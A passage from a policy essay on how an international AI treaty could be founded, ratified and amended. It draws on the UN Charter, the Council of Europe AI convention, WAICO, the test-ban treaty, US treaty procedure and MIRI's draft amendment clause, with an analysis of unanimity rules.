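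### The United Nations in 1945

No earlier agreement required the founders of the United Nations to act unanimously, but their power was very unequal. *Research note on the UN Charter*, a short study by Van der Merwe and Hadshar for Forethought, describes how little was left to decide by the time most members arrived. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on the basic structure at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington between August and October 1944. At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin insisted on a veto for the great powers. The San Francisco conference, where 50 countries signed the Charter, did not begin until 25 April.

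At the San Francisco conference, the great powers could block smaller countries' amendments to the UN Charter. Australia tried to keep the veto out of the peaceful settlement of disputes, and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the conference that it could defeat the veto but would be tearing up the Charter, and he tore up a copy. The Charter could not take effect until all five future permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. Each great power therefore had a veto over the founding of the UN as well as over later decisions.

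Civil-society groups helped to get human rights and education into the text. But van der Merwe and Hadshar note that governments ignored these groups on security, and that the US State Department had left out groups it disagreed with.

The process that produced the UN Charter was poor by the standard of fair drafting. Actual consent gives the Charter more support, since every member accepted it, including some 140 countries that joined later. But many of those had been colonies in 1945 and could only accept the terms as they stood. Hypothetical consent also supports the Charter fairly well. The League of Nations had failed partly because the United States never joined, and Congress had made clear that it wanted a veto this time. A country that did not know whether it would be large or small might well have preferred a United Nations with the veto to none. It is harder to believe that such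 a country would have given the veto to those five members permanently. France, which had to be persuaded to take its seat, got it largely because Churchill wanted another European power to balance American influence.

### Who would found an AI organisation?

Forethought's draft treaty would set up an organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, qualify because the chip industry depends on them. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, because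 including it might keep China away. China could join later but would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one.

The nine countries have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population, and the United States alone would have a majority of the votes. Forethought concedes that the choice is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control, since the likely alternative is that one country decides everything. That gives the other eight a reason to join, but it is a weaker reason for Brazil or Nigeria to accept the result, because being ruled by nine countries might be only slightly better for them than being ruled by one.

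Forethought would offer such countries a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, if they agreed not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The share of profits is a real payment for consent. But countries shouldn't have to give up anything for the promise about sovereignty, which mostly repeats the UN Charter's ban on UN members using force against another state's territory or independence. The members would also decide by their own vote which outsiders were in good standing.

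A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), considers the possibility that the first AGI project becomes so powerful that it governs the world in practice. It argues for a coalition of democracies over a body that includes every country. One reason it gives is that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion is a gain of only one. If each tenfold increase counts the same, this shows that avoiding a dictatorship matters most. But counting this way makes the exclusion of more than seven billion people seem negligible, even though each of them has as good a claim to a say as anyone in the coalition.

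The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31% thought so. The difference is worrying, though opinions about government at home are weak evidence of how countries would vote in a world body. Forethought presents all this work as tentative and does not plan to develop it further.

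William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, would leave more of the rules until later. In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, he proposes that the United States commit in advance to pausing its most advanced AI development for one month when AI starts to speed up technological progress dramatically. A panel of experts, guided by agreed benchmarks, would decide when that point had come. During the month, a convention would draft treaties on issues such as further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

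Those delegates would "provide input", but MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still be "calling the shots". He compares this with the UN, whose Charter he describes as almost wholly American. But Van der Merwe and Hadshar found that Britain had contributed a good deal and had let the United States take the credit, to keep American voters' support. The UN's timeline is also awkward for MacAskill's plan. The San Francisco conference took two months even with most of the text ready, and the State Department had been drafting seriously since 1942. MacAskill expects people to do much of the work beforehand, and hopes that AI will help the delegates to think faster. But if they arrived without drafts of their own, a month would give them little time to do more than sign the American one.

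In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention* (2024), Guerreschi and Savio propose starting with weaker states. As few as seven diverse countries would begin the process, attract dozens more, and convene a global constituent assembly on AI and digital communications. Its charter would become binding if 65% of the participating states ratified it. The United States and China could join on equal terms, or with moderately more power than the other states.

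Guerreschi and Savio take the American founding as their model, but they mistakenly write that nine state legislatures had to ratify the Constitution. Ratification required nine popularly elected state conventions, and the mistake matters because Madison's best argument depended on those conventions. If governments alone ratified the new charter, an assembly convened in the name of the world's people would have its work approved by ministers. It is also unclear whether the charter would bind participating states that voted no, as the Constitution in 1788 did not.

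This assembly would have a much better claim to speak for the world than Forethought's nine founders. But if the United States and China stayed away, its limits would not cover most of the training runs that people worry about. Guerreschi and Savio think the members would at least gain bargaining power, which is plausible. For the same reason, Forethought suggests that the smaller democracies form a coalition before they approach the United States. Such a coalition could also include India, Brazil or Kenya, which would make the founding much more just.

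### Founding in an emergency

Any of these plans might have to wait for a disaster. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis, because a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens vetoes. Their main example is the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter international rules for banks. They wrote in March 2026, before the US-China dialogue, but their argument still applies.

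An emergency can strengthen the founders' claim to authority by providing evidence that the danger is real. Madison had to establish the danger by argument, and the case for AI treaties now rests largely on forecasts. If no government can tell who will be hurt next, an emergency may also make governments choose a little more like Rawls's delegates. Wilkinson and colleagues find that crises tend to produce lasting rules when they harm all the major powers alike and have a clear cause. COVID-19 was large enough, but governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines, and few lasting international rules or institutions came out of it.

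The same conditions weaken other parts of the claim. Frightened governments have less time to read a text, and a weaker veto makes it harder to refuse unfair terms. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how, after the 2008 crisis, institutions dominated by rich countries imposed new rules on many poorer countries that the crisis had harmed. Emergency rules can also remain in force after the emergency ends. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to act against the financing of terrorism, in a resolution with no end date.

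Who caused the crisis also matters. If an American company's model did the damage, it would be odd for that to give the United States the right to write the world's rules. A government's claim would be even more suspect if it could declare the emergency itself. MacAskill's panel of experts would help, as long as the United States did not appoint all the members.

Governments can adopt a treaty quickly and still bind only the states that consent to it. The Chernobyl nuclear accident happened in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that required prompt warning of such accidents from the states that accepted it. Prompt warning was fairly easy to promise, but a ban on large training runs would be much harder to agree on in five months. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft treaties now and keep them ready. This would also be fairer if the drafters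 used the time to bring in countries that would have no influence once a crisis began.

An emergency justifies only the measures needed to deal with it. A sudden disaster could give a few governments good reason to stop dangerous training runs at once, but not to decide who owns the resources of space. An emergency convention could adopt a short halt with an expiry date and send its other proposals to each country for ratification. The US Constitution took nine months to ratify in 1787 and 1788. MacAskill's best guess is that the intelligence explosion would build up over several months or a few years, so there might be just enough time for ratification.

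## What does ratification add to a signature?

Ratification once let a king check that his envoy, who might negotiate a treaty weeks away from home, had followed instructions. As parliaments gained power over foreign policy, they used the time between signing and ratification to approve or reject what ministers had signed.

A state that has signed a treaty can still decline to become a party until it ratifies. The United States signed the treaty founding the International Criminal Court on 31 December 2000, and in May 2002 a new administration told the United Nations that it did not intend to become a party. The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, under President Biden, and could give similar notice.

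The interim duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose, described earlier, is narrow. A state that has only signed the training-run treaty does not have to admit an inspector or report a run. If it had to, signing would have much the same effect as ratifying.

Ratification commits a state to the treaty, but until the treaty enters into force, the state has only the same narrow duty as a signatory. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, even that duty lapses if entry into force is unduly delayed.

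### Where the two AI agreements stand

The Council of Europe convention had 21 signatures by its second anniversary in September 2026, according to the organization's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). On 23 October, its status table still showed only one ratification, by the European Union.

The Union took 20 months to ratify the convention after signing it. It signed on 5 September 2024 "subject to its conclusion at a later date", in the words of the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026. The vote was 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The member governments approved the convention on 21 April, and the Union ratified it on 15 May.

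The convention needs four more ratifications, and at least three must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. The 27 EU countries are unlikely to ratify, because the Council of the EU decided that the subject falls within the EU's exclusive powers and that only the EU should become a party. That leaves 19 of the Council of Europe's 46 members. Fifteen of them have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The fourth ratification could come from another of these members or from a non-member signatory such as Japan or Canada.

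The EU has ratified a treaty alone before. In 2017, its Court of Justice ruled that the EU had exclusive power to ratify the Marrakesh Treaty, which makes it easier to copy books for blind people, and the EU then ratified it. No EU country has sought to ratify the treaty separately since the ruling, according to KEI (2024), a group that works on intellectual property.

The EU decision leaves EU member states one way to join the AI convention. The Union wants 27 votes in the conference of the parties. If it cannot get them, the European Commission should propose letting the member states accede alongside the Union. But the conference will adopt its voting rules only after the convention is in force, so this route cannot help bring it into force.

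If four suitable signatories ratified during December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. Until it is in force, the Council of Europe cannot invite countries that took no part in the drafting to join. Some of the delay has a good reason. Switzerland's government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but wants to change Swiss law first so that the country can comply.

WAICO has moved faster. Twenty-nine countries became founding members by signing its agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Georgia, one of the eight, has also signed the Council of Europe convention.

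The standing committee of China's legislature voted to ratify the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), 113 days after the signing ceremony. China was the first country to ratify, and WAICO had 38 founding members by then, according to a commentary in 经济日报, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree and told the foreign ministry to notify China, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

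That decree took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. The article gives the same date for the agreement's entry into force, but this may be an error based on the decree's date, since the Chinese commentary eleven days earlier described WAICO as still being set up. The article also reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the text. The Chinese and Russian announcements do not give the number of ratifications WAICO needs, its voting rules, or the procedure for amending the agreement, so its 38 signatures are weak evidence of how close it is to starting work.

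### Why wait for other states?

Most treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them, though a treaty could bind each state as soon as that state ratifies. Treaties set a minimum because a state may be willing to accept a limit only if others do too. An inspectorate with only one or two member states would also struggle to pay its staff.

The minimum can be a simple number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 was to take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, whichever countries those were. Hungary was the 65th, on 31 October 1996, so the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. If the United States stayed out, its chemical companies would face trade restrictions and its government would have no seat on the convention's executive council. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to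 26, five days before it took effect.

A treaty that requires only a set number of ratifications can also take effect without the countries that matter most. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021 after 50 ratifications, none of them from a country with nuclear weapons.

Drafters can avoid this by requiring ratification from countries that account for a set share of the activity they want to limit. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, needed 55 ratifications to take effect, including rich and former communist countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced about 36%. After it abandoned the protocol in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had produced about 17%. Russia used this position to its advantage. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for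 Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. The protocol took effect in February 2005.

An AI treaty could enter into force once the states that have ratified it hold a set share of the world's computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the systems studied and China about 15%. On those figures, a 55% requirement would let the United States block the treaty from entering into force by refusing to ratify. China could do the same on its own only if the requirement exceeded 85%.

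### The test-ban treaty's list of 44

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. It can take effect only after 44 listed states have ratified it. All 44 took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia wanted the list to cover India, Pakistan and Israel, so that they would not have to give up testing while those countries remained free to test.

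India objected that the list put pressure on it to join a treaty it opposed, and it blocked the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Even after the treaty was adopted, the list let India stop it from taking effect.

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. About 178 states have ratified it, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which shows that a state can withdraw even a ratification before the treaty enters into force.

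Requiring ratification by every state on a long list can easily block a treaty, even if nearly all of them are willing. Suppose each of 44 states has an independent 95% chance of ratifying. The chance that all of them do is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. If any 40 of the 44 were enough, the chance would be about 93%. In practice, states' decisions affect one another. Pakistan is unlikely to ratify before India, and many people think China is waiting for the United States. This can help, since one ratification may lead to others, but several states can also use one refusal to excuse their own.

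The treaty has still been useful. A preparatory commission has built most of a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, and no other country is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since 1998. But the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. The states that have ratified may hold conferences on how to bring that about sooner, but they cannot remove a state from the list of those that must ratify first.

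### Naming the United States and China

Suppose the training-run treaty could start only after the United States, China and any 20 other states had ratified it. Neither of the two leading powers would have to stop its large runs while the other continued. A list of two required states is also far less likely to keep the treaty from starting than a list of 44. But either government could prevent the limit from applying to anyone by not ratifying, and the second to ratify could demand concessions from the first. Each might also wait to see what the other did.

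The United States and China have solved part of this problem before. On 3 September 2016, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping formally joined the Paris climate agreement together in Hangzhou, so neither had to go first. The agreement needed 55 parties that together accounted for 55% of the world's emissions, and it took effect two months later. Joint ratification would be harder for an AI treaty that needed the Senate's approval, because a president could not guarantee that the Senate would approve it by the agreed date.

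Drafters could also divide the treaty. A secretariat, incident reports and shared testing methods could start after any 20 states ratified, while the limit on training runs would take effect only after the United States and China had both ratified. If one of them had not ratified after two years, the other parties could decide whether to apply the limit among themselves. A limit without either power would leave out most of the largest runs, but the other parties would at least have a choice that the test-ban treaty does not offer.

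### Getting a treaty through Washington

The US Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree. When all 100 vote, 34 can block a treaty. In March 1920 the Treaty of Versailles, which founded the League of Nations, won a majority of 49 to 35 but fell seven votes short of two thirds.

Presidents can also make executive agreements, which bind the United States under international law as a treaty does. A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary law that both houses of Congress pass before or after the agreement is made. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers. Executive agreements make up more than 90% of the country's international agreements since the Second World War.

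Whether an agreement is submitted as a treaty or as a congressional-executive agreement can decide whether it is approved. In 1993 the North American Free Trade Agreement passed the House by 234 votes to 200 and the Senate by 61 to 38. It would have failed as a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate. Trade agreements often have special voting rules, but most other bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so a congressional-executive agreement on AI would probably still need support from both parties.

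The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on would probably need only a sole executive agreement to become binding. A limit on training runs would be harder, because the government would probably need a statute to impose it on American companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty which does not itself operate as domestic law needs a statute before American courts can enforce it. A treaty might therefore need the approval of two thirds of the Senate and then a statute passed by both houses, whereas a congressional-executive agreement could combine the approval and the statute in one bill.

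### Do treaties outlast executive agreements?

Senate approval might still be worth the trouble if other governments could rely on a treaty for longer. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko tested this in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), using the State Department's published lists of agreements in force to see how long nearly 8,000 agreements lasted. The United States concluded them between 1982 and 2012, and most were executive agreements.

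The method, called survival analysis, estimates how likely an agreement is to end in a given year if it has lasted until then. It can include agreements that are still in force, whose final length is unknown. Small differences in this yearly probability add up over time. In a hypothetical example, if one type of agreement had a 2% chance of ending each year and another had a 4% chance, about 67% of the first type and 44% of the second would remain after 20 years. Nyarko found that treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after adjusting for differences such as subject matter.

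Nyarko's explanation is that a president who uses time and political support to win over two thirds of the Senate shows other governments that the United States is serious. But presidents do not choose the form at random. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon signed two arms-control agreements with the Soviet Union. The limit on missile defences was a treaty with no end date, which lasted until 2002. The limit on offensive missiles was an executive agreement, approved by Congress and designed by the two governments to last five years. The treaty lasted longer largely because the two governments had meant it to. Statistical methods can adjust for some differences of this kind, but not for those missing from the data.

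The study is also weaker evidence about compliance than it may seem. An agreement can end because it expired, a better one replaced it, or a party withdrew, and a government can break an agreement that remains on the list. The data end in 2012, so they exclude President Trump's withdrawals from two Senate-approved arms-control treaties in 2019 and 2020, which he made without asking the Senate. Nyarko's result is a reason for China to prefer a treaty if it can get one, but it would be a poor reason to reject an executive agreement on training runs if the Senate would not approve a treaty.

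### Is ratification worth the wait?

A government can arguably make a promise for its people if their representatives approved it. Ratification gives representatives a chance to approve it, but how far they use that chance depends on the country. The European Parliament held a recorded vote. Britain's government can normally ratify a treaty if Parliament does not object within 21 sitting days. Mishustin accepted the WAICO agreement by decree, and the Chinese committee that approved it does not face competitive elections. The number of ratifications is therefore the number of governments that have committed themselves, which may differ greatly from the number of peoples consulted.

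The American rule is stricter but not obviously more democratic. The 17 least populous states have 34 senators and, by the 2020 census, about 7% of the population. Those senators could block any treaty if they voted together, though they would be unlikely to. The two-thirds requirement is easier to defend as a protection against hasty commitments than as a way to find out what most Americans want.

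Ratification also comes late, because other governments have already agreed to the official text by the time parliaments see it. Parliaments can usually only accept or reject it. The Council of Europe convention permits no reservations except one for federal states. Consultation before signature could have more influence. Kazakhstan published a document on the WAICO agreement for public comment until 15 July 2026, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. It signed the agreement on 16 July, which left little time to act on any comments.

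The faster the technology changes, the more a delay in ratification matters. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it falls to about a sixth of its original level in the 20 months that the Union took to ratify. A compute threshold set at 10²⁴ FLOP at signature would have to drop to about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP by ratification to cover equally capable models. In the 113 days that China took, the computation needed would fall by only about 29%.

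Much of the delay may come before any careful scrutiny begins, since a treaty can wait for months before a parliament looks at it. The International Labour Organization's constitution partly addresses this by normally giving members a year to bring each new labour convention before their competent authorities, usually the legislature. Members remain free not to ratify it. An AI treaty could set a limit of six months, which would remove some of the delay while keeping the decision democratic.

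### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it takes effect. A state can normally stop by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party. The founding treaty of ECOWAS, the Economic Community of West African States, came into force provisionally on 28 May 1975, the day its members signed it.

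Applying a treaty provisionally from signature does not guarantee that its institutions will start work. In 1991 the West African states adopted a protocol for a court of justice that applied provisionally from signature and needed seven ratifications to enter fully into force. It got them in 1996, but the court had no judges until 2001, according to Afronomicslaw. An AI inspectorate could have the same problem if governments applied its rules at once but waited for ratification before paying for inspectors.

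Provisional application can also put a treaty into effect without parliament's approval. In 1994 Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. Russia applied the treaty provisionally, but its parliament never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators relied on that provisional application when they ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia argued that its constitution did not allow it to accept such arbitration without parliament's approval.

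Governments should therefore be careful about which parts of an AI treaty they apply early. Incident warnings and exchanges of testing methods cost little and are easy to stop, so they could reasonably begin at signature. A ban on large training runs, or a duty to dismantle data centres, could cause losses that a later vote against the treaty would not reverse. If the danger is urgent enough to justify a temporary ban before ratification, the ban should have an early expiry date. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

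## What happens when every party must accept an amendment?

The parties to an AI treaty will probably want to change it within a few years, and they may disagree about how. Under a rule of unanimity, every party must accept a change before it takes effect. This rule follows from the idea that a state is bound only by what it consents to. But it also lets one party block a change that all the others want, as Rhode Island did under the Articles of Confederation.

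### Two versions of one treaty

If a treaty has no amendment clause, Articles 39 to 41 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention apply. A state that wants to amend the treaty for everyone must notify all the parties, and each may take part in negotiating the change. The amendment binds all of them only if all of them accept it. If only some accept it, it takes effect among them under Article 40. The old treaty still governs relations between a state that has accepted the amendment and one that hasn't.

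Suppose 40 states have agreed to inspect every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and 30 of them accept an amendment that lowers the limit to 10²⁴. The new limit governs 435 of the 780 pairs of states, and the old limit governs the other 345. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP now needs an inspection in the 30 states that accepted the amendment, but not in the other ten.

The 30 parties would therefore bear the burden of the lower limit and still face the danger from the other ten, much as if those ten had never joined. Companies in the 30 might also move medium-sized training runs to the ten.

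The result is different if the 30 states want to raise the limit, say to 10²⁶ FLOP. They would still have a duty to the other ten to keep to the old limit, so an uninspected run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would breach that duty even if the rest of the 30 did not object. Under the default rule, one state can hold the others to the existing limit, but it cannot stop them from adopting a stricter one among themselves. For a safety treaty, this is better than giving each state a veto over every change.

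Article 41 limits side deals between a few parties. Unless the treaty allows such deals, they are lawful only if it does not prohibit them, they leave the other parties' rights and duties alone, and they do not undermine the treaty's purpose. The United States and China could agree to inspect each other's runs at a lower limit than everyone else's, but not to stop inspecting each other, because the other 38 states rely on those inspections.

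All these rules give way if the treaty has its own amendment clause.

### Article 28 of the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe convention on AI prevents two versions from existing by making an amendment wait for every party. Article 28 has six steps:

1. A party, the Conference of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers proposes an amendment. The Committee represents the governments of the Council of Europe's 46 member states.
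2. The Secretary General sends the proposal to all the parties.
3. The Conference of the Parties gives the Committee its opinion, unless the Conference made the proposal itself.
4. The Committee considers the proposal and may approve it.
5. The approved text goes to the parties for acceptance.
6. The amendment takes effect on the thirtieth day after all the parties have reported their acceptance.

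An amendment can fail at the fourth step even if every party wants it, because the Committee does not have to approve it. Many of the governments on the Committee may not be parties. If the convention entered into force for the European Union and four member states, the other 42 governments on the Committee would not be parties. Japan and Canada would have no vote on the Committee even if they became parties.

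At the last step, any one party can stop the amendment. Article 28 has no deadline for acceptance and does not require a reason for refusing, so a government can block a change by never putting it before its parliament. A slow government has almost the same effect as one that opposes the amendment. If the European Union took as long to accept an amendment as it took to ratify the convention, the other parties would have to wait 20 months even if they had all accepted within a week.

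Amendment also gets harder as more parties join the convention, because each of them must accept the change. Supporters of a change could instead propose one of the "further instruments" on specific issues that the preamble allows for. It could bind only the states that joined it. Different states would then have different rules again, but this is less of a problem for human rights than for dangerous training runs. If Norway adopts stricter rules on how its officials use AI, Norwegians are better protected whatever Switzerland does.

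### Article XIV of the MIRI draft

The website version of MIRI's draft has a similar rule. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV*, any party may propose an amendment, which goes to the Director-General of the treaty's agency and then to all the parties (paragraph 2). At least one third of the parties must support considering it, which would be 14 states out of 40 (paragraph 3). All the parties must then accept it, "with no negative votes" (paragraph 4). This procedure covers the main text, including the voting rules, while definitions and technical limits are easier to amend.

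If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives every party a veto over amendments, which it says is meant to protect the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it. MIRI's draft cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a precedent, but the NPT's rule is looser. An NPT amendment needs a majority of the parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers and all parties on the IAEA's board, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

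If every party must accept an amendment, any one of them can block changes that would strengthen the treaty as well as changes that would weaken it. The draft controls AI mainly by controlling chips. According to the annotations, the treaty would probably need an update if researchers found a way to build powerful AI that depended less on chips. A new definition might be enough, but if the update required a new article, a single party could block it.

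Paragraph 5 is harder to interpret. If the treaty's Executive Council recommends a proposal, the changes "will be considered approved if no State Party rejects it within 90 days". Doing nothing therefore counts as approval, unlike under paragraph 4, where a government must act to accept an amendment.

One way to reconcile paragraphs 4 and 5 is to treat paragraph 5 as a second route to acceptance. Every party would keep its veto but would have to use it within 90 days on proposals that the Council recommended. A slow parliament could then no longer hold up an amendment by accident. Another reading relies on the different verbs. Paragraph 5 makes a change "approved", while paragraph 4 is about when an amendment is "ratified", so each party might still have to accept the change after the 90 days, and paragraph 5 would achieve very little.

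I think the confusion probably comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model for much of their treaty. The convention treats amendments and simpler changes separately. According to *CWC Treaty Article 15*, a conference adopts an amendment if a majority of all parties vote for it and none vote against it. The amendment binds every party 30 days after all the states that voted for it have ratified it. The convention has 193 parties, so 97 of them could adopt and ratify an amendment that also bound the 96 that had abstained or stayed away.

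Silence counts as approval only in the convention's procedure for administrative and technical changes to its annexes. The convention's Executive Council recommends a change, and the parties have 90 days to object. If a party objects, the next conference of the parties decides. MIRI's paragraph 5 has nearly the same wording, but it appears in the article on amendments and provides for no further vote after an objection. MIRI seems to have taken a rule for small changes and applied it to large ones.

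The ninety-day deadline needs fixing, and this would be easy to do. Ninety days may be too short for a parliament to approve a major amendment, so a careful government might reject the proposal just to keep its options open. A small foreign ministry might miss the deadline and accept the amendment unintentionally.

MIRI's November 2025 version replaces this procedure with one that requires only the consensus of the Executive Council, as MIRI confirms in its summary. At first, the United States and China could therefore change the agreement by themselves. Scher and colleagues rightly argue that an agreement is most flexible when few parties have to approve a change, but this flexibility comes from taking the vote away from everyone else. A third country that joined would have to accept whatever the two powers agreed or give 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that time it would have to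 cooperate with steps to ensure that it could not develop superintelligence after leaving.

### The economic theory of unanimity

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made the classic argument for unanimity in an 1896 essay on taxation. If a public project is worth more than it costs, some way of dividing the cost must leave everyone better off. Wicksell therefore wanted legislators to vote on each project together with the taxes to pay for it, and to try different ways of dividing those taxes. If they found no division that everyone would accept, the project was probably not worth the money.

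Suppose 20 parties consider an amendment to create an inspection service. It would cost $100 million a year and be worth $10 million a year to each of 19 parties, but nothing to the twentieth. If all 20 paid equally, the twentieth would lose $5 million a year and refuse. If the other 19 paid the whole bill, each would still gain about $4.7 million a year, and the twentieth would have no reason to object. If the service were worth only $4 million a year to each of the 19, or $76 million in total, any division of the cost would leave at least one party worse off. Under majority rule, however, 11 parties could still approve the service and make the other nine pay for it.

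Wicksell knew that some people would refuse a good proposal in the hope of a better deal, and was willing to settle for a vote that was nearly unanimous. The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned this problem into a general theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked how many people out of a group of N should have to agree before the group can act, and called this number K. Each choice of K has two costs:

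- External costs are the losses a person expects from decisions that others make against their wishes. They fall as K rises, and reach zero when K = N, because anyone can then veto a harmful decision.
- Decision costs are the time and effort that people spend on reaching agreement. They rise with K, and rise steeply near unanimity, because each of the last few people knows that the group needs their vote and can charge for it.

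The best rule is the K that minimizes the sum of the two costs. If a group of 21 parties raised its requirement from 14 to 18, it might avoid $6 billion in harm from bad decisions and add $2 billion in delay costs. If going from 18 to 21 would avoid only another $1 billion in harm and add $5 billion in delay costs, the group should stop at 18. The theory gives no special status to a simple majority. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want a high K for decisions that could hurt them badly and a low K for routine ones.

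External costs reach zero under unanimity only if they exclude the harm that people suffer when the group fails to act. This weakness in the theory matters a great deal for AI. The political scientist Douglas Rae objected in 1975 that an arrangement everyone once accepted can become harmful as conditions change, while unanimity keeps it in place. Suppose better training methods make a 10²⁴-FLOP run as dangerous as a 10²⁵-FLOP run used to be, and one party vetoes a proposal to lower the compute limit. The other parties then face a danger they never agreed to, even though nobody outvoted them.

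### How often would everyone agree?

The chance that every party accepts an amendment can fall quickly as the number of parties grows. Suppose each party has a 95% chance of accepting and decides independently. With 21 parties, the number of signatories to the Council of Europe convention in September, the chance that all accept is 0.95²¹, or about 34%. With 38 parties, the number of founding members of WAICO, it is 0.95³⁸, or about 14%. WAICO's actual rule may not require every member to accept an amendment.

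If two thirds were enough, 14 of the 21 parties or 26 of the 38 would have to accept an amendment. The table compares the two rules and also includes a less popular amendment that each party has a 70% chance of accepting.

| Parties | Chance that each accepts | All must accept | Two thirds must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 95% | 34% | over 99.99% |
| 38 | 95% | 14% | over 99.99% |
| 21 | 70% | 0.06% | 72% |
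| 38 | 70% | 0.0001% | 66% |

For unanimous acceptance to have an even chance, each party would need to be about 97% likely to accept if there were 21 parties, and about 98% likely if there were 38. Under the two-powers rule in MIRI's later version, an amendment would pass about 90% of the time if each power were 95% likely to accept.

The table understates the chance of unanimous acceptance for two reasons. First, governments don't decide independently. Allies often act together, and many small states would follow the United States or China. If 21 parties belonged to three blocs that each decided as one, and each bloc had a 95% chance of accepting, the chance that all 21 would accept would be about 86%. Second, negotiators can revise an amendment until the doubtful governments are satisfied, so the proposals that reach a formal decision are those with the best prospects.

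However, the calculation treats 95% as fixed for each government, and the voting rule itself can make a government less likely to accept. A state that would accept an amendment if two thirds were enough may refuse when every party must accept, because it can ask for something in return.

### The World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which now has 166 members, has made decisions by consensus for three decades. Its members adopt a decision without a vote if nobody present formally objects. Consensus is slightly weaker than unanimity because a member that is absent or silent does not block the decision. The WTO's founding agreement allows a vote when consensus fails, but *On the Rocks* (Wolfe and Ungphakorn, 2025) found that members had voted only once, in July 1995, to admit Ecuador. That vote was a mistake because there was already a consensus.

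Wolfe and Ungphakorn think regular voting would destroy the organisation. If a majority ordered the United States to scrap its farm subsidies, Congress would refuse. China, India and the European Union would also refuse to follow rules they could not accept at home. This practical argument for unanimity also applies to AI, because a vote to lower a training limit achieves little if the country with the largest data centres ignores it.

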